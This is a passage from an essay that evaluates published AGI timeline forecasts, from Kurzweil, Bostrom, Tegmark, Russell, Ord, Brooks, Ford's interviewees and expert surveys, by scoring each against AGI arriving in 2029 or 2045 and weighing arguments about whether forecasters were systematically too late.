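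Errors in years also don't reflect when people made their forecasts. If AGI arrives in 2029, Müller and Bostrom's respondents will have expected a 27-year wait that took 16 years, while Ford's mean implied an 81-year wait that took 11. If it arrives in 2045, the actual waits will have been 32 years for the poll and 27 for Ford's mean. Kurzweil, who named his date in 1999, will have expected to wait 30 years and waited 46. By this measure, Ford's mean does worst of the three on either date.

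### Scoring whole distributions

Scoring a forecast by distance counts only its central estimate and ignores the uncertainty around it. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord lists keeping the point estimate and throwing away the error bars among the most common mistakes. Ford's survey was easy to misread this way. The news page skimmth.is reported that researchers saw a 50% chance of AGI by 2099, but 2099 is the average of the years by which 18 people each gave AGI a 50% chance, not the year by which the group as a whole gave it an even chance.

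To estimate that year, suppose each interviewee thought AGI had the same chance of arriving every year, provided it hadn't arrived already. Each guess then determines a probability curve. A guess of 50 years, for example, implies a chance of about 10% by 2026. Averaging the 18 curves, as Grace and colleagues did with their respondents' curves, gives an 11% chance of AGI by 2026 and a 50% chance by about 2078, 21 years before the published mean. The four earliest guesses account for more than half of that 11%.

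Adamczewski points out that medians avoid this discrepancy, because taking the median of the years gives the same answer as taking the median of the probabilities. For Ford's list, that answer is 2093. The assumption behind the curves also credits some people with more uncertainty than they had. It assumes Brooks saw a 3% chance of AGI by 2026, although he was certain that AGI was much further off.

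Each forecast has a distribution, so it can be scored against AGI arriving in a particular year. For Kurzweil, the table spreads the probability evenly over the ten years either side of 2029, the range he gave in 1989.

| Forecast | Chance given to 2029 | Score | Chance given to 2045 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's 1989 range | 4.8% | −4.4 | 0% | minus infinity |
| Müller and Bostrom, combined | 2.2% | −5.5 | 1.1% | −6.5 |
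| 2016 survey | 1.1% | −6.5 | 1.1% | −6.5 |
| Ford's 18 guesses | 1.2% | −6.4 | 0.8% | −7.0 |

The differences in score are much smaller than the errors in years suggest. Ford's mean and the 2016 survey's 50% year are 38 years apart, but the two panels would score almost the same if AGI arrived in 2029, because a few of Ford's interviewees expected it early. The 2012–13 polls would beat both by only about a point. Kurzweil would score best if AGI arrived in 2029 and worst if it arrived in 2045. If asked, he might well have put some probability outside his range, but it would have to be small for the range to be informative.

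### Bostrom and Tegmark

Bostrom wanted to move probability in the poll towards later dates but gave no numbers. Suppose he had doubled the chance of HLMI arriving after 2075 from 10% to 20% and reduced the probability of every earlier year in proportion. Each earlier year would keep eight ninths of its probability, and the score for an arrival in 2029 would fall by 0.17 points. If AGI arrives soon, Bostrom's adjustment went in the wrong direction, but a change of that size would have lowered the score only slightly.

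Bostrom's reasons for the adjustment have held up better than the adjustment itself. He wrote that researchers typically underestimated how hard it is to make a system perform robustly on real-world tasks, which fits the slow progress of household robots. His claim about language looks weaker. It was then common to think that understanding language as well as a human adult was as hard as building human-level AI, and Bostrom added that anyone who managed it would be at most "a very short step" from general intelligence. ChatGPT appeared eight years after the book, and four years later AI still couldn't do most physical work. Either the step is longer than he thought, or chatbots don't understand language as an adult does. More recently, Bostrom has said that nobody can rule out AGI within a year or two.

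In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom deserves credit for warning readers about small samples and unreliable opinions, and for giving the 10%, 50% and 90% years. Readers who remembered the 10% year of 2022 as well as the 50% year of 2040 knew that AGI might come early.

Tegmark's main claim was that experts disagree and nobody knows when AGI will arrive. No arrival date could refute that claim, but it also gets no credit under any scoring rule. His range was also narrower than it looked. Even the digital utopians, his most optimistic group, mostly expected AGI to take twenty to a hundred years from 2017, which means 2037 at the earliest. An arrival in 2045 would fit both that range and the poll medians very well, but one in 2029 would fall outside the range. By 2026 Tegmark was saying that most serious technical people he knew had stopped talking about AGI as decades away.

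### Russell and Ord

Russell's eighty years is the least accurate estimate that any of these authors gave as their own, if he meant a 50% chance by then. It points to 2099, like Ford's mean, so it would be just as late on either test date. He also presented it as a correction to his colleagues' forecasts, which were already too late on both dates. In his favour, he was forecasting superintelligence, a later milestone than AGI, and he wrote in the preface to *Human Compatible* that he and his field "cannot predict exactly how the technology will develop or on what timeline".

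Elsewhere in *Human Compatible*, Russell gave a much earlier estimate for something nearly as important. He called it possible, "perhaps even likely", that within a few decades machines would do essentially all routine physical and mental labour more cheaply than people, in a passage Hanson quotes in *Russell's Human Compatible*. If AGI arrived in 2045, it would fit that statement far better than his eighty-year estimate. An early arrival would count most against his claim of "breathing space", since readers of the 2019 edition would have had ten years if AGI arrived in 2029. In October 2025, Russell signed a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until it could be done safely.

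Ord gave a 50% chance of AI more intelligent than humanity this century. If such AI arrives at any point before 2100, he scores −1. An estimate of 90%, closer to what the surveys implied, would score −0.15, so he would lose points for being more cautious than his source.

In 2020 Ord wrote that even those who urged caution agreed AGI was "decades, not years" away. That would be false if AGI arrived by the earlier test date, 2029, only nine years after the book, but true if it arrived in 2045, the later one. The surveys did not support so firm a claim, because the 2016 respondents had collectively given AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025. Ord treated the middle of the distribution as if it were the whole, a habit he now warns against. His median for transformative AI is now 2038, with an 80% interval from about three years away to more than a hundred.

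### Kurzweil and Brooks

If AGI arrives in 2029, Kurzweil will have the best forecast in these books by a wide margin, and he will have held it for thirty years while most experts disagreed. He would deserve credit for that, but less than it first seems, because the guesses Ford collected ranged from 2029 to 2200 and someone was bound to look good. Three anonymous researchers guessed 2118, perhaps only because it was a round hundred years away, and they would be exactly right if AGI arrived that year.

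Kurzweil was right that computing power would keep growing exponentially and that experts extrapolating from their own difficulties would underestimate the result. His general approach also had support, since Grace and colleagues cite a long-running study in which crude statistical extrapolation produced better forecasts than political experts did. But his argument relied mostly on the falling price of computation. According to Timelines Wiki, he predicted in 2001 that by 2023, $1,000 would buy as much computation as a human brain performs. Graphics cards at roughly that price in 2023 were at least ten times too slow by his own estimate of the brain.

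Kurzweil still expects AGI in 2029. Language models have brought other forecasters closer to that date, but the models improved mostly for reasons other than the hardware trend. Developers spent vastly more on each model, and algorithms improved much faster than even Cotra had assumed. Kurzweil did tell Ford that software would also advance exponentially, so his picture was broadly right, but the hardware trend alone doesn't support his date.

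Brooks's AGI guess is unlikely to prove more accurate than the mean in Ford's book, since AGI would have to arrive after 2149. But he has done more than anyone else in the book to make his forecasts checkable. His *Predictions Scorecard* assigns a colour to each kind of error, including red for predictions that turned out too pessimistic. He also said he might recolour a successful "no earlier than" prediction if the event had still not happened years later. No other author in this group published a rule for marking their own predictions wrong. He still doesn't expect machines to have even a six-year-old's understanding of people before 2050.

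Ford's list includes no forecast of his own, so he can't be judged early or late. He published all 18 forecast years instead of only the average, so anyone can recalculate it.

### The case that nearly everyone was too late

The best argument for this view doesn't depend on AGI having arrived. A forecaster who has weighed the evidence properly shouldn't be able to predict which way their next revision will go. If they expect to move their date earlier next year, they should move it now. Yet between 2020 and 2026 most forecasters moved in the same direction, many of them several times. Mowshowitz thought many of the November 2026 revisions corrected an earlier failure to update, since AI companies had been describing their internal pace of progress for months.

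Shorter-range forecasts also underestimated AI progress. Todd gave intervals for five formal forecasts, which allows a small test of calibration. Three outcomes fell inside his intervals, and in the other two cases AI progressed much faster than he had expected. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, AI had almost reached the LEAP experts' end-of-2026 forecast for the length of software tasks before the spring 2026 survey closed.

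On this reading, Bostrom and Russell made expert opinion less accurate by correcting it. Both thought the typical researcher's dates for AGI were too early, while Kurzweil, whom many researchers dismissed, thought they were too late. Readers who accepted the median dates would have planned on having decades before AGI arrived.

However, much of this evidence may come from one surprise. Forecasters who all underestimated large language models would all revise in the same direction afterwards, just as the estimates from Ford's interviewees would all be too late together. Revisions also haven't always gone one way. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later at the end of 2025, then earlier again.

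The panels have a defence that the individuals lack, because their distributions were wide and an early arrival does not refute a wide distribution. By the straight-line method, the 2012–13 polls gave HLMI a 26% chance of arriving by the end of 2029, and the 2016 survey gave it 14%. Width alone does not make a forecast good, since a forecaster can always avoid refutation by claiming to know less. But the panels did show some knowledge. Someone who had spread AGI evenly over the two centuries from 2013 would score −7.6 whenever it arrived, worse than either panel on both test dates. People who quoted only "2040" or "2061" can't use the panels' defence, because they left out the part of the forecast that allowed for 2029.

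### The case that no verdict is due

As of 5 December 2026, the evidence that AGI was close still consisted mostly of forecasts. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave only a 25% chance of AGI before 2039, even assuming that it arrives this century, and the median superforecaster's date was 2047. If either group is right, the polls in *Superintelligence* and *Life 3.0* were close, and the people who moved their estimates to 2027 or 2028 were further off.

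*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* gives several reasons why AGI could still be more than ten years away. AI keeps mastering benchmarks, but nobody knows whether one more layer of ability remains or ten. Companies can't keep multiplying their spending on computation indefinitely. The largest recent gains have come in subjects where answers are easy to check, whereas an AI learning to run a profitable café would first have to run many unprofitable ones. Ord thinks that if scaling hasn't produced extremely powerful AI by the early or middle 2030s, the reason may be that AGI needs new ideas, as Russell and LeCun argued in 2018.

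Comparisons can also mislead because early forecasts can be proved wrong sooner than late ones. A forecast of AGI in 2027 can be proved wrong within 13 months, and Kurzweil's by the end of 2029, but the 2016 survey's median can't be shown to be too early until 2061. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2030, the late forecasters will look far wiser than the early ones, but the evidence will barely distinguish between them. Those years without AGI would take half a point off the 2012–13 polls' score and about a quarter of a point off the 2016 survey's.
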